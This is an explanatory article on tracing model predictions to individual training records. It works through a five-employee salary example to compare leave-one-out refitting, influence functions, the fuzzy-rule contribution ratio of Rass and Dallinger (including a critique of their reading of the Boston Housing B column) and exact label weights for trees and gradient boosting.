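# Tracing a model's predictions to individual training records: contribution shares and influence functions

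## What it means to trace a prediction to training records

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behavior to individual training examples. An attribution method takes a prediction, or a more general rule the model has learned, and gives every training example a score. Someone can then sort the examples by score and read the top ones, usually to look for mistakes. *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (Rass and Dallinger, 2025) describes a typical case in which a person has a dataset that others collected, finds that a model would learn something unwanted from it, such as lower pay for women, and needs to know which rows to correct or remove.

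Methods differ, sometimes greatly, in what their scores measure. Even in a very small model, a single training example can supply part of a prediction that would be the same without that example.

### A salary model with five records

Suppose a company wants to predict salaries from years of experience and has a table of five employees. Each row is a *training record*, made up of input values (here only the years) and a *label*, the value the model should predict (here the salary, in thousands of dollars). Training records are also called "training examples", "training points" or "instances".

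The model is a straight line, predicted salary = a + b × years. Fitting it means choosing its *parameters*, a and b, from the data. This requires a *loss*, which measures how bad a prediction is. The usual loss for a line is the squared difference between label and prediction, and the best line has the smallest total loss over all five records. For this table, that line is predicted salary = 30 + 2.5 × years.

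The company now interviews an applicant with five years of experience, and the model predicts 42.5. This prediction is the *query*, the output we want to trace to training records.

| Record | Years | Salary (label) | Model's prediction | Residual | Prediction for the applicant if the company deletes this record and refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 |
| B | 2 | 36 | 35 | +1 | 42.3 |
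| C | 4 | 42 | 40 | +2 | 42.0 |
| D | 6 | 38 | 45 | −7 | 45.0 |
| E | 8 | 54 | 50 | +4 | 39.5 |

A record's *residual* is its label minus the fitted model's prediction for it. Employee D earns 38 and the line predicts 45, so D's residual is −7 and the loss on D is 49.

The *gradient* is the list of derivatives of a loss with respect to the parameters. It gives the rate at which the loss on a record would rise with a slight increase in each parameter. For D the two entries are 14 (for a) and 84 (for b). Both are positive because the line already runs above D's salary, and raising it further would increase the error. For E, whose salary lies above the line, they are −8 and −64. Every record with a non-zero residual would have a smaller loss under some other line, and the fitted line is the compromise at which the five gradients add up to zero. If a record with a non-zero gradient is removed,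 the remaining gradients no longer add up to zero, so the best line changes.

The same definitions apply to large models. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters, compared with two for the line, and a language model's label is typically the next piece of text.

### Three questions about one record

"Which employee is responsible for the 42.5?" sounds like one question. It can mean at least three things.

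*How strongly does this record show the pattern?* Take the rule "if experience is long, then salary is high". Suppose experience starts to count as "long" after four years and fully counts at eight. Then E meets the condition fully, D meets it halfway, and the others do not meet it at all. The degree to which a record meets the condition, from 0 to 1, is its firing strength for the rule. Rass and Dallinger build on it with a contribution ratio, which compares the size of one rule's term in a record's prediction with the sizes of all the rules' terms. The score describes how a record and a fitted model match, and computing it does not require considering a different training set.

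Tracing a prediction can mean asking how much of it comes from each training record. When a line is fitted by least squares, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. For the applicant, the weights on records A to E are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Multiplying each weight by that record's salary gives contributions of 3.0, 5.4, 8.4, 9.5 and 16.2, which add up to the prediction of 42.5.

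Tracing a prediction to a training record can also mean asking how the prediction would change if the record were absent, which requires imagining a different training set. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) defines a training point's effect on a prediction this way.

Employee A's salary contributes 3.0 of the predicted 42.5. But if we delete A and refit the line, the prediction is still exactly 42.5, because A was already on the line and the other four records determine the same line without it. Both numbers are correct. The 3.0 measures A's contribution to the original prediction, so it is a mistake to read it as the amount the prediction would fall without A.

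We compute shares to answer questions about the pattern or about what the prediction is built from. If the question is how the prediction would change without a record, we use influence functions, which are formulas that use derivatives to estimate the effect of deleting the record without refitting the model.

The word "attribution" causes a related confusion in research on language models. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that researchers use it both for finding a source that supports an output and for finding a training source that influenced the output. One of their running examples is a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. An encyclopedia page with that figure supports the answer even if the page was never in the training data. Conversely, attribution methods sometimes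 flag training texts as influential even when they have nothing to do with the output's content.

### Deleting a record and refitting

The direct way to find out what would change without a record is to delete it, fit the model again on what remains, and compare. If $f(x_q)$ is the prediction for the query and $f_{-i}(x_q)$ is the prediction after refitting without record $i$, then

$$\text{removal effect of record } i = f_{-i}(x_q) - f(x_q).$$

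The literature usually calls this the leave-one-out effect. One can compute it for a prediction, a parameter or a loss. Some papers subtract in the other direction, so signs may differ between papers.

In the salary table, removing D raises the applicant's prediction by 2.5, and removing E lowers it by 3.0. E therefore affects this prediction more, even though D has a much larger residual. E is at the end of the range, with no record beyond it to constrain the fitted line. Finding the record with the largest residual therefore can't replace refitting the model without each record.

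Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that the procedure works for any kind of model, makes no assumptions about the shape of the loss, and is easy for laypeople to understand. But it requires one refit per record. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* gives an example with 222 penguins and a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that predicts a penguin's sex from its measurements. Scoring all the birds takes the original fit and 222 more, which is quick for a small forest. But if a model takes a day to train and has 1,000 training records, the refits take almost three years of computing. They are independent, so they can run in parallel, and the resulting models can be stored and reused for later queries. Neither option helps much if training the model even once takes a lot of computing.

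A second problem is that single deletions often change very little. Deleting the most influential of the 222 penguins shifted the predicted probabilities by only 1.2 percentage points on average. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) describes a similar distribution for image classifiers, in which most examples have little effect when removed and a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the large effects. Some of the images with large effects looked mislabelled or ambiguous, so this measure may help find errors in the data.

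Part of the reason is that one record among n contributes only one n-th of the average loss. The other part is redundancy. If the salary table contains a hundred copies of every row, the fitted line stays the same, but deleting one copy of D raises the applicant's prediction by only about 18 dollars, because ninety-nine identical records remain. Deleting the only D in the original table raised it by 2,500 dollars. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the general point that deletion suppresses the information unique to a record and leaves whatever it shares with others. Deleting all hundred copies of D raises the prediction by the full 2,500 dollars, considerably more than the 1,800 dollars we would get by multiplying the effect of one deletion by a hundred. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related records often have a joint effect larger than the sum of their individual effects. So when an unwanted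 pattern comes from many similar rows, each row may look harmless when tested alone. Rass and Dallinger give two reasons for not relying on deletion, its computing cost and the fact that removing one record may not noticeably change whether a rule is statistically significant.

Even a small effect can be measured without noise for the salary line, because least squares has a single best answer and every refit finds it. Neural network training starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in random order, so retraining on identical data will in general give a different model, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Comparing a single run with the record to a single run without it therefore mixes the effect of the deletion with random variation between runs. The standard remedy is to train repeatedly and average the results,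 which multiplies an amount of computation that was already too large. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed per record grows with the inverse square of the error one will tolerate, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Refitting is still the reference procedure for removal effects, because it computes them by definition. Whether it should be the reference for attribution in general is disputed. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues that it should not. If a model correctly predicts a query that is an exact copy of a training record, that record should come out as the most influential, yet deleting it may barely change the prediction. This observation is correct, and it shows that people sometimes want to know something other than the effect of removal, perhaps something closer to a share. It does not show that refitting gives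 a wrong answer about removal. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws a sensible rule from recent work of this kind, which is to first choose the quantity one wants to know and then ask how well a given approximation estimates it. By that rule, failing to match the refits counts heavily against an influence function but hardly at all against a share, because a share is not an estimate of their results.

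### Rows and columns

Attribution to training records concerns the rows of the table, while the much better-known *feature attribution* concerns the columns. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the input values of the query. For the applicant, 12.5 of the predicted 42.5 comes from the five years of experience (2.5 × 5), and the other 30 is the starting salary that the line assigns to everyone. Employees A to E do not appear in this explanation because it takes the parameters 30 and 2.5 as given. Attribution to records treats those parameters as a product of the data, so they could have been different if the data had been different.

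Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, add attribution to a model's internal components, such as single neurons, and argue that the same few techniques recur in all of these fields. Removal, for example, can mean blanking out part of an image or leaving out a training image and retraining, then seeing how the prediction changes. Feature attribution and data attribution still serve different needs. If a salary model predicts lower pay for women, feature attribution can show that the gender column lowers the prediction for a particular applicant, but it cannot identify the employee records that produced that column's coefficient, which someone cleaning the data would need to find.

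### From regression diagnostics to language models

The study of how single records affect a model began in statistics, where one outlier can shift a regression line arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel described the influence function in 1974 as a tool of robust statistics. In 1977, R. Dennis Cook proposed the measure now known as Cook's distance, which adds up the squared changes in all of a regression's predictions when one observation is left out. Koh and Liang brought influence functions into modern machine learning in 2017 by computing them without building the huge matrix of second derivatives in the formula. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits that paper with starting the current surge of methods. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues scaled the technique up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied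 a version of it to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, storing compressed gradients so that they don't all have to be recomputed for each new query.

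## The contribution ratio: how strongly a record sets off a rule

Rass and Dallinger designed their method for someone who is checking a salary table for discrimination and may have a few hundred rows and no large model. The checker writes a suspected pattern as an if-then rule and uses a regression to test whether the rule helps to explain the labels. If it does, the checker uses a simple ratio to choose ten records to read. The ratio takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it measures only how strongly a record sets off the rule, which is narrower than its purpose suggests.

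### From a written rule to a number

The checker writes the rules before looking at the data. Someone who writes rules to match the data will probably find them confirmed, because the same data supplied both the hypothesis and the test. Rass and Dallinger therefore avoid the common methods that generate fuzzy rules from the data. One of their example rules expresses a prejudice against hiring women who might become pregnant: "if age is capable of childbearing then employment is unlikely".

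A checker without a particular suspicion can let the software combine every category of every input with every category of the label. If each input and the label have three categories, this gives nine rules per input, and by default the software also joins inputs in pairs. Many of these rules are implausible. If an implausible rule is significant, the data may contain an error.

Fuzzy logic turns words such as "low" and "high" into numbers that a regression can use. It lets a value belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. The software spaces triangular categories evenly across the range of each numeric column. A value at a triangle's peak belongs fully to that category, and the degree falls in a straight line to zero on either side.

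In the table of five employees, experience runs from 0 to 8 years, so "low", "medium" and "high" peak at 0, 4 and 8. Employee D, with six years, belongs to both "medium" and "high" with a degree of 0.5. For a text column such as gender, the degree for "female" is 1 if the record has that value and 0 otherwise. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", the software takes the smaller degree. A woman with six years of experience therefore has a firing strength of 0.5 for the rule condition "experience is high and gender is female".

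The software also turns the rule's conclusion into a number. For "then salary is low", it multiplies the salary at the peak of the "low" category by the firing strength. If that peak is at 30,000 dollars, a record that half meets the condition gets the value 15,000. This product is the rule's function, $f_j(x_i)$, where $j$ numbers the rules and $x_i$ stands for the input values of record $i$.

### Fitting and testing the rules

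The functions become the inputs of a linear regression:

$$r(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1(x) + \dots + \beta_{m-1} f_{m-1}(x).$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ is the same for every record, and each coefficient $\beta_j$ determines how much rule $j$ adds to or subtracts from a prediction.

There can be too many rules for ordinary least squares to handle. Rass and Dallinger tried their software on Boston Housing, among other datasets. It is a table of house prices and neighbourhood characteristics from the early 1970s. R Documentation's *Boston* lists 506 rows and 14 columns, one of which is the price. With three categories per column and conditions on one or two of the 13 inputs, there are 2,223 possible rules. Many overlap almost completely, and because there are more coefficients than rows, ordinary least squares has no single best answer.

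The method therefore uses the LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty to the squared error. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a number λ that the user chooses. A rule that improves the fit too little to offset its penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero, and the software drops every rule whose coefficient is smaller than 10⁻⁸. It also removes near-duplicate rules and can discard rules with low priority, for example because few records satisfy them.

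A surviving rule may still reflect chance, so each one goes through a significance test. The usual test for a regression coefficient does not work here because the penalty has pulled the coefficients towards zero. Rass and Dallinger tried refitting the survivors by ordinary least squares and testing those coefficients, but this produced either very few or very many significant rules. They settled on a method that van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013) introduced in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, which corrects the LASSO coefficients $\hat\beta$ as follows:

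$$\hat b = \hat\beta + \hat\Theta X^{\top}(y - X\hat\beta)/n.$$

Here $X$ has one row per record and one column per rule, $y$ contains the labels, and $y - X\hat\beta$ gives the residuals. If the residuals still correlate with a rule's column, the penalty has suppressed part of that rule's effect, and the formula adds it back. The matrix $\hat\Theta$ accounts for overlap between rules. Building it takes one extra LASSO fit per rule to predict that rule's column from all the others. Under the right conditions, the corrected coefficient approximately follows a normal distribution, so the software can compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the true coefficient is zero. The default significance level is 0.05.

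Those conditions are demanding. van de Geer and colleagues assume that the number of rules with a real effect is small compared with √n / log p, where n is the number of records and p the number of candidate rules. This quantity is about 3 for 506 records and 2,223 rules. Their main theorem also assumes that no rule's column is, in the underlying population, an exact combination of other columns. Rass and Dallinger acknowledge that their way of generating rules creates such combinations. As they note, the calculation still runs when there are more rules than records, because it never inverts the matrix $X^{\top}X$, but this does not make the p-values reliable. For large sets of automatically generated rules, it seems safer to read the p-values as a rough screening score.

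Testing many rules adds to the problem, because about one in twenty useless rules would pass at the 0.05 level even if the p-values were valid. Rass and Dallinger recommend a stricter threshold when there are many rules, such as the one given by the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

### From a rule back to records

Once a rule for an unwanted pattern passes the test, the checker needs to know which records to read. Having rejected deletion as too costly and too insensitive, Rass and Dallinger look instead at the terms of the model they have already fitted. The contribution ratio of rule $j$ for record $i$ is

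$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{|\beta_j f_j(x_i)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k f_k(x_i)|}.$$

A rule's contribution ratio for a record is the size of the rule's term in the prediction for that record, divided by the total size of all the terms. For each rule, the software lists the ten records with the highest ratios.

Suppose three rules have the terms 3, −2 and 1 for a record, and the intercept is zero. The absolute values add up to 6, so the ratios are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The prediction is only 2, because the negative term cancels part of the other two.

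The calculation takes one pass over records and rules, and the software has already computed every $f_j(x_i)$ for the regression. With 506 records and 433 rules, it needs about 219,000 multiplications, plus some additions and divisions, so tracing the rules back to records adds very little to the computing needed to fit and test them. Deleting each record in turn and retesting all 433 rules would require about 219,000 LASSO fits, on top of refitting the main model 506 times.

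The example of the five employees shows what makes the ratio high. We fit three rules to their salaries, one each for low, medium and high experience, using ordinary least squares without a penalty or an intercept. A record that fully meets one of the conditions gets a term of 30.6, 39.1 or 50.6 thousand dollars.

| Record | Years | Salary | Firing strength for "high experience" | Terms for low, medium and high | Contribution ratio of the "high experience" rule |
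|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30.6, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 36 | 0 | 15.3, 19.6, 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 42 | 0 | 0, 39.1, 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 38 | 0.5 | 0, 19.6, 25.3 | 0.56 |
| E | 8 | 54 | 1 | 0, 0, 50.6 | 1 |

E ranks first because its whole prediction comes from this rule. D, whose salary is much lower than one would expect from six years of experience, ranks second.

Rass and Dallinger state that the ratio is a heuristic and "has no statistical foundation". They introduce it to find the records that made a rule significant, but the formula measures how much the fitted rule contributes to a record's prediction. A record can fit a rule perfectly and still have had little effect on the size of the rule's coefficient. *Fuzzy-Regression XAI*, Dallinger's documentation for the software, uses the field name "mostAffectedCsvRows" for the lists of ten. This is a better description, because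 the lists contain the rows whose predictions depend most on the rule, relative to the other rules.

### Limits that follow from the formula

Each record's ratios add up to 1 across the rules, but a rule's ratios have no fixed total across the records. In the table, the ratios of the "high experience" rule add up to 1.56, and in a larger table the total could be in the hundreds. The ratios therefore can't be used to claim that ten records account for 80% of a pattern. That requires a score that divides a total among the records, as label weights do.

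Dividing by the other terms also lets a weak match outrank a strong one. Suppose a record meets a rule's condition to degree 0.01, which gives a term of 0.03, and sets off no other rule. Its ratio is 0.03 / 0.03 = 1. The record with terms 3, −2 and 1 meets the same condition fully but gets only 0.50. Records with a single weak term are quite possible after the LASSO has removed most rules. Only the firing strength itself measures how strongly a record makes a rule fire, although Rass and Dallinger describe the ratio that way. If a record sets off no surviving rule and the sum leaves out the intercept, the ratio is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

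The consequences are worse for rules about categories, which include the most obvious rules about discrimination. Every woman fully meets the condition "gender is female", so the numerator for "if gender is female then salary is low" is the same for all of them, and only the denominator determines their order. If the gender term is 3 for every woman, a woman whose other terms have a total size of 3 gets a ratio of 0.50, and one whose other terms have a total size of 27 gets 0.10. The top ten records therefore belong to the women for whom the other rules contribute least, who may not be the women the company underpaid.

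The formula doesn't include salaries, so a record's own label affects its ratio only through the coefficients, which depend on all the labels together. Two employees with identical inputs therefore always have identical ratios, even if someone typed one of their salaries incorrectly. D's salary of 38 is the most suspicious number in the table of five, but correcting it to 45 and refitting only changes D's ratio from 0.564 to 0.563. Anyone using the lists to find wrong labels has to compare the labels separately.

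Because the ratio uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a rule raises or lowers a prediction. Rass and Dallinger chose this deliberately, but it can make rules look important when they cancel each other out. If three rules contribute terms of 100, −100 and 1, the first two each get a ratio of almost 0.50, even though together they add nothing to the prediction. The third rule supplies the whole prediction but gets a ratio of 0.005.

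The coefficient's sign also determines whether a rule raises or lowers the prediction. When the label is a salary or a house price, a rule's function is a positive number, so a positive coefficient raises the prediction even if the rule ends in "then salary is low". In Dallinger's sample output for the artificial salary data, "if experience is very low then salary is very low" has a coefficient of −0.198. This rule lowers the predicted salary of inexperienced people, as its wording suggests, but only because the coefficient is negative. A checker who reads only the rule and its ten records could easily get the direction wrong.

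An older method, RuleFit, handles part of this better. It also fits a linear model to rules with a LASSO penalty, but it extracts the rules from decision trees fitted to the data. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) measures how much a rule matters for a prediction by multiplying the size of its coefficient by |r(x) − s|, where r(x) is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it does not, and s is the fraction of training records on which it fires. The result is how much the prediction would change if one removed the rule and adjusted the intercept to compensate. For a rule that fires on 2% of training records, |r(x) − s| is 0.98 when the rule fires and 0.02 when it does not.

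This centring makes the score independent of how someone words a rule. In a table with only men and women, a model can use "gender is female" with one coefficient, or "gender is male" with the opposite coefficient and a different intercept, and make the same predictions. RuleFit's measure gives each employee the same score in both versions. The contribution ratio gives every man zero in the first version and every woman zero in the second, so the wording determines which gender appears in the list.

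RuleFit's measure still uses absolute values. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) criticises it because a rule that dampens the effect of an input with its own linear term raises that input's measured importance, when it should lower it.

A different difficulty arises when two rules fire on the same records with the same strength, because the data then determine only their combined effect. In the example with terms 3, −2 and 1, the 3 could belong entirely to one rule, or each rule could have 1.5. The even split reduces the ratio from 0.50 to 0.25 but leaves the prediction at 2. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) states the general result that a LASSO problem has either one solution or infinitely many, all of which give the same fitted values.

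Near-ties are common in practice too. In *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017), Pantazis and colleagues searched for alternative solutions and found several on almost every dataset they tried, with nearly identical accuracy on held-out data. Rass and Dallinger cite this work to explain why their own rules change so much with λ. Because of near-ties, the contribution ratio can give different lists of ten records for the same predictions.

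Rules that share a condition and differ only in their conclusion are an extreme case. Each function is the same firing strength multiplied by a constant, so one function is a multiple of the other. The Boston Housing results include two such rules, "if NOX is medium then MEDV is low" and "if NOX is medium then MEDV is very high", where NOX is the concentration of nitric oxides and MEDV is the median home value. Both have positive coefficients and very small p-values. If the software builds the functions as Rass and Dallinger describe, the two rules contain the same information about each neighbourhood. Having both in the model is then not evidence of a complex relationship with exceptions, although Rass and Dallinger interpret the conflict that way.

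The paper also doesn't make clear whether the sum in the ratio includes the intercept. The regression numbers its rule functions from 1 to m − 1, but the sum runs from 1 to m, and the list of symbols counts the intercept among the m functions. The sum may include the intercept under a shifted numbering, or the upper limit may be a slip. Including the intercept can change the ranking. With an intercept of 6 in the sum, the record with terms 3, −2 and 1 gets 3 / 12 = 0.25 for the first rule, and the record with the single weak term gets 0.03 / 6.03 = 0.005. Without the intercept, the weak record came first. The intercept hardly matters in Dallinger's sample output, where it is about 10 and the salaries are in the tens of thousands.

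One might try to repair the ratio by dividing over the records instead, so that the scores for one rule add up to 1. The coefficient then cancels:

$$\frac{|\beta_j f_j(x_i)|}{\sum_l |\beta_j f_j(x_l)|} = \frac{|f_j(x_i)|}{\sum_l |f_j(x_l)|}.$$

The constant from the rule's conclusion also cancels, leaving only the record's firing strength relative to the others. Records that match the rule weakly can no longer reach the top of the ranking. But the regression now has no effect on the order, so someone could produce the same list by sorting the table, without fitting anything. For a rule about gender, every woman gets the same score.

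It is not entirely clear which version the software computes. Dallinger describes the contributions as "row-normalized" in a matrix that has one row per rule. Taken literally, this means dividing each contribution by the rule's total over all records. If "row" instead refers to a row of the uploaded table, the description matches the ratio in the paper.

### What the experiments tested

Rass and Dallinger begin with a sanity check on artificial data that combine columns of random numbers with a column that determines the label. No rule containing a random column was significant, and the rules that matched how the data were generated had coefficients at least ten times as large. This first test is sensible but easy, because the true relationship has no noise and corresponds directly to the rules' own categories.

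On Boston Housing, the default settings produced 433 significant rules and a mean error of 3.81%. Rass and Dallinger compare this accuracy to that of current machine learning models. The dataset has 506 rows, so there is nearly one rule per row, and a model that large can fit a table closely even if many of its rules capture noise. The significance test also assumes only a few real effects, far fewer than the number of rules found. With conditions on only one input, five categories instead of three and λ = 0.1, the error rose to 10% and the rules were easier to interpret.

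One of these simpler rules is "if B is high then MEDV is very low", with a p-value of 0.0245. Rass and Dallinger describe B as the proportion of Black residents and take the rule as evidence of racial discrimination in the data. That is not how the dataset defines B. According to Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, from an open-source project on fairness in machine learning, the column contains

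$$B = 1000\,(B_k - 0.63)^2,$$

where $B_k$ is the proportion of Black residents. B is 396.9 when there are no Black residents, falls to 0 at 63%, and rises again to only 136.9 when all residents are Black. With five evenly spaced categories between 0 and 396.9, "high" covers values from about 198 upwards and has its peak near 298. This corresponds to neighbourhoods where at most about 18% of residents are Black, with the peak at about 8%. A neighbourhood with a Black majority cannot meet the condition at all.

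So the rule concerns places with few Black residents, the reverse of the published interpretation. There is also little evidence for it, since its support of 0.0099 amounts to five of the 506 rows. The racism in this dataset is in the column itself. According to Fairlearn, the dataset's creators chose the formula because they assumed that racial self-segregation raises house prices, and other researchers found no evidence for this. The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, removed the dataset after users raised its fairness problems. This example shows that if-then rules are easy to read, but a reader can still be confidently wrong about what a column means.

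The third dataset is the closest to the method's purpose. A script generated salaries for about 3,000 fictional employees from their grades, university, experience and other characteristics. It gave women less experience on average, which lowered their pay indirectly. Without any hint about this, the software found the rule "if gender is female then salary is low". Whether it found that rule directly depended on λ and on how long the LASSO ran. Rass and Dallinger report that with other settings, the same conclusion followed from several other rules together. That may be enough to detect the bias, but a checker trying to trace it would have several lists of ten records instead of a single list for the pattern.

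In a harder variant, Rass and Dallinger replaced the men's salaries with random draws from one distribution and everyone else's with draws from another. Both distributions had the same mean and variance but different skew, so comparing average salaries would not reveal the difference. Of the eight rules about gender alone that the paper lists, only "if gender is male then salary is medium" was significant, with a negative coefficient and a p-value of 0.0088. A Bonferroni correction for just these eight rules would require a p-value below 0.00625, and the software tested many more rules. This result is therefore too weak to count as a detection by the standard that Rass and Dallinger recommend.

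All of these experiments test whether the method finds rules. Rass and Dallinger report no test of whether the ten records it lists for a rule are the ones that need correcting. The salary data could not easily provide one, because the script applied its bias to women in general, which leaves no small set of wrong rows to find. A proper test would be to lower the salaries of, say, fifty known women and count how many appear in the lists. The formula already suggests a problem, because a woman whose salary was lowered will have exactly the same ratio as a woman with the same inputs whose salary was left unchanged.

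## Shares that add up to the prediction

Additive shares are scores for individual training records that, unlike contribution ratios, add up to a stated total across all the records. The total is often the prediction, but some methods divide up the model's accuracy or the amount by which training reduced its error. The same record can have very different shares of these totals.

### From a line to a forest

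Least squares has the simplest shares. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row of inputs per record and a column of ones for the intercept. The fitted model's predictions for the training records are

$$\hat y = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

Statisticians call $H$ the hat matrix because it puts the hat on $y$. Each row contains the label weights for one record's prediction. For a new query, its inputs take the place of the corresponding row of the first $X$. With only one input, as in the salary table, the weight on record $i$ is

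$$w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_q - \bar x)(x_i - \bar x)}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}.$$

The five employees average four years of experience, and the sum in the denominator is 40. The weight on E for the applicant with five years is therefore 1/5 + (1 × 4)/40 = 0.30.

A weight can also be negative. For an applicant with no experience, the weights on A to E are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so E's salary of 54 contributes −10.8 to the prediction of 30. If E earned more, the line would be steeper and start lower.

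The formula for the weights contains no labels, so D's weight in the first applicant's prediction is 0.25 whether D earns 38,000 dollars or 380,000. The weight is the rate at which the prediction changes with the label, so adding 1,000 dollars to D's salary and refitting the model raises the prediction by exactly 250. Deleting D is a different change, and it raised the prediction by 2,500.

A regression tree sorts records into groups, called leaves, using yes-or-no questions about their inputs. Its prediction is the average label in the query's leaf, so every record in that leaf has the same weight and all other records have none. If each leaf must contain at least two employees, the best single question for the salary table is whether experience exceeds three years. The applicant with five years of experience falls in the leaf with C, D and E, so each of them has a weight of 1/3 and the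 prediction is 44.7.

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so its label weights are the averages of the trees' weights. Suppose a second tree splits on whether experience exceeds seven years and groups the applicant with A, B, C and D, giving each of those records a weight of 1/4. Averaged over both trees, the weights on A to E are 0.125, 0.125, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.17. Most forests train each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement, and a record that appears twice in a sample counts twice in that tree's weights.

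We calculate a tree's weights with its questions fixed, even though the labels helped determine those questions. In the first tree, C's prediction is also 44.7, with a weight of 1/3 on E. If E's salary rises from 54 to 70, the weight implies that C's prediction rises to 50. But if we refit the tree to the new table, the best question becomes whether experience exceeds five years. C moves into a leaf with A and B, and its prediction falls to 36.

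### Exact weights for gradient boosting

Gradient boosting also adds up trees, but it fits each tree to the residuals left by the previous trees. A label therefore affects a prediction both directly and through the residuals that later trees receive. In *AXIL*, Geertsema and Lu (2023, revised 2026) prove that the prediction is still a weighted sum of labels if the loss is squared error and the trees' structure stays fixed.

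The model starts by predicting the average label for everyone. Tree $t$ then replaces each residual with the average residual in its leaf, and the model adds a fraction λ of that average to its prediction. λ is the learning rate. If $W_t$ is the matrix that averages within the leaves of tree $t$, the update is

$$\hat y^{(t)} = \hat y^{(t-1)} + \lambda W_t\,(y - \hat y^{(t-1)}).$$

All these operations are linear in the labels. If the earlier predictions are $K_{t-1}y$, the new ones are $K_t y$, with

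$$K_t = K_{t-1} + \lambda W_t\,(I - K_{t-1}).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $I - K_{t-1}$ turns labels into the residuals that tree $t$ fits. Every entry of the starting matrix $K_0$ is $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of records. After the last of $T$ trees, row $i$ of $K$ contains the label weights for prediction $i$, which Geertsema and Lu call AXIL weights.

The paper's smallest example has four records with labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, two trees and λ = 1/2. The first tree puts records 1 and 2 in one leaf and 3 and 4 in the other. The second tree pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The weights in record 1's prediction change as follows.

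| | Weight on record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 | Prediction for record 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| After the first tree | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 |
| After the second tree | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.75 |

Record 4 has zero weight in the prediction for record 1 only because the learning rate λ is 0.5. Geertsema and Lu attribute the zero to the fact that the two records never share a leaf. For a general λ, the weight is (1 − 2λ)/4, which is 0.2 at λ = 0.1 and −0.25 at λ = 1. It can be negative because a higher label for record 4 raises the first tree's prediction for record 3. This leaves record 3 with a smaller residual, which the second tree averages with record 1's.

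### Computing one row at a time

The full matrix has $N^2$ entries, so storing it for a million records would take 8 terabytes. Explaining one prediction requires only one row, and Geertsema and Lu's main contribution is a way to compute that row without the rest of the matrix.

The method goes through the trees in reverse order and keeps two lists with one number per record. The list $h$ starts with a 1 for the record whose prediction we want to explain and zeros elsewhere. The list $k$ starts with zeros and collects the weights. For each tree, the method averages $h$ within each leaf, multiplies the averages by λ, then adds the result to $k$ and subtracts it from $h$. After processing the first tree in the model, it adds the average of what remains in $h$ to every entry of $k$.

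In the example, $h$ starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). The second tree's leaves give (1/4, 0, 1/4, 0), so $h$ becomes (3/4, 0, −1/4, 0). The first tree's leaves then give (3/16, 3/16, −1/16, −1/16). Now $k$ is (7/16, 3/16, 3/16, −1/16), and the average of the remaining $h$ is 1/16. Adding that average to each entry of $k$ gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), the last row of the table.

Each tree requires one pass over the records, so explaining a prediction takes $O(TN)$ time for $T$ trees and $N$ records, while computing the full matrix takes $O(TN^2)$. A variant of this pass handles queries outside the training data. After training, the method needs only the learning rate and a list of which records are in each leaf. With 100 trees and 10 million records, explaining ten predictions took 121 seconds on a desktop processor.

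### What the weights can and cannot rank

Each row of $K$ sums to one, so adding 1,000 dollars to every salary adds 1,000 dollars to every prediction. When every tree uses all the records, each column also sums to one, so every record has the same total weight across the predictions for the training set.

Adding up each record's label weights therefore can't identify the most important records overall, because every record would get a total of exactly 1. The totals are informative only for a chosen set of queries, such as this year's applicants. If the trees train on random subsets of records, the overall totals can differ from 1, but then they also reflect which records the sampling included.

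Geertsema and Lu first checked the weights by raising individual labels by one standard deviation while keeping the trees fixed. AXIL's scores correlated perfectly with the resulting changes in predictions, compared with average correlations of about 0.67 for TREX and 0.28 for BoostIn, two other attribution methods for boosted trees. AXIL's perfect correlation was guaranteed, because the test measures exactly what its weights define, but the result does show that the other two methods measure something else.

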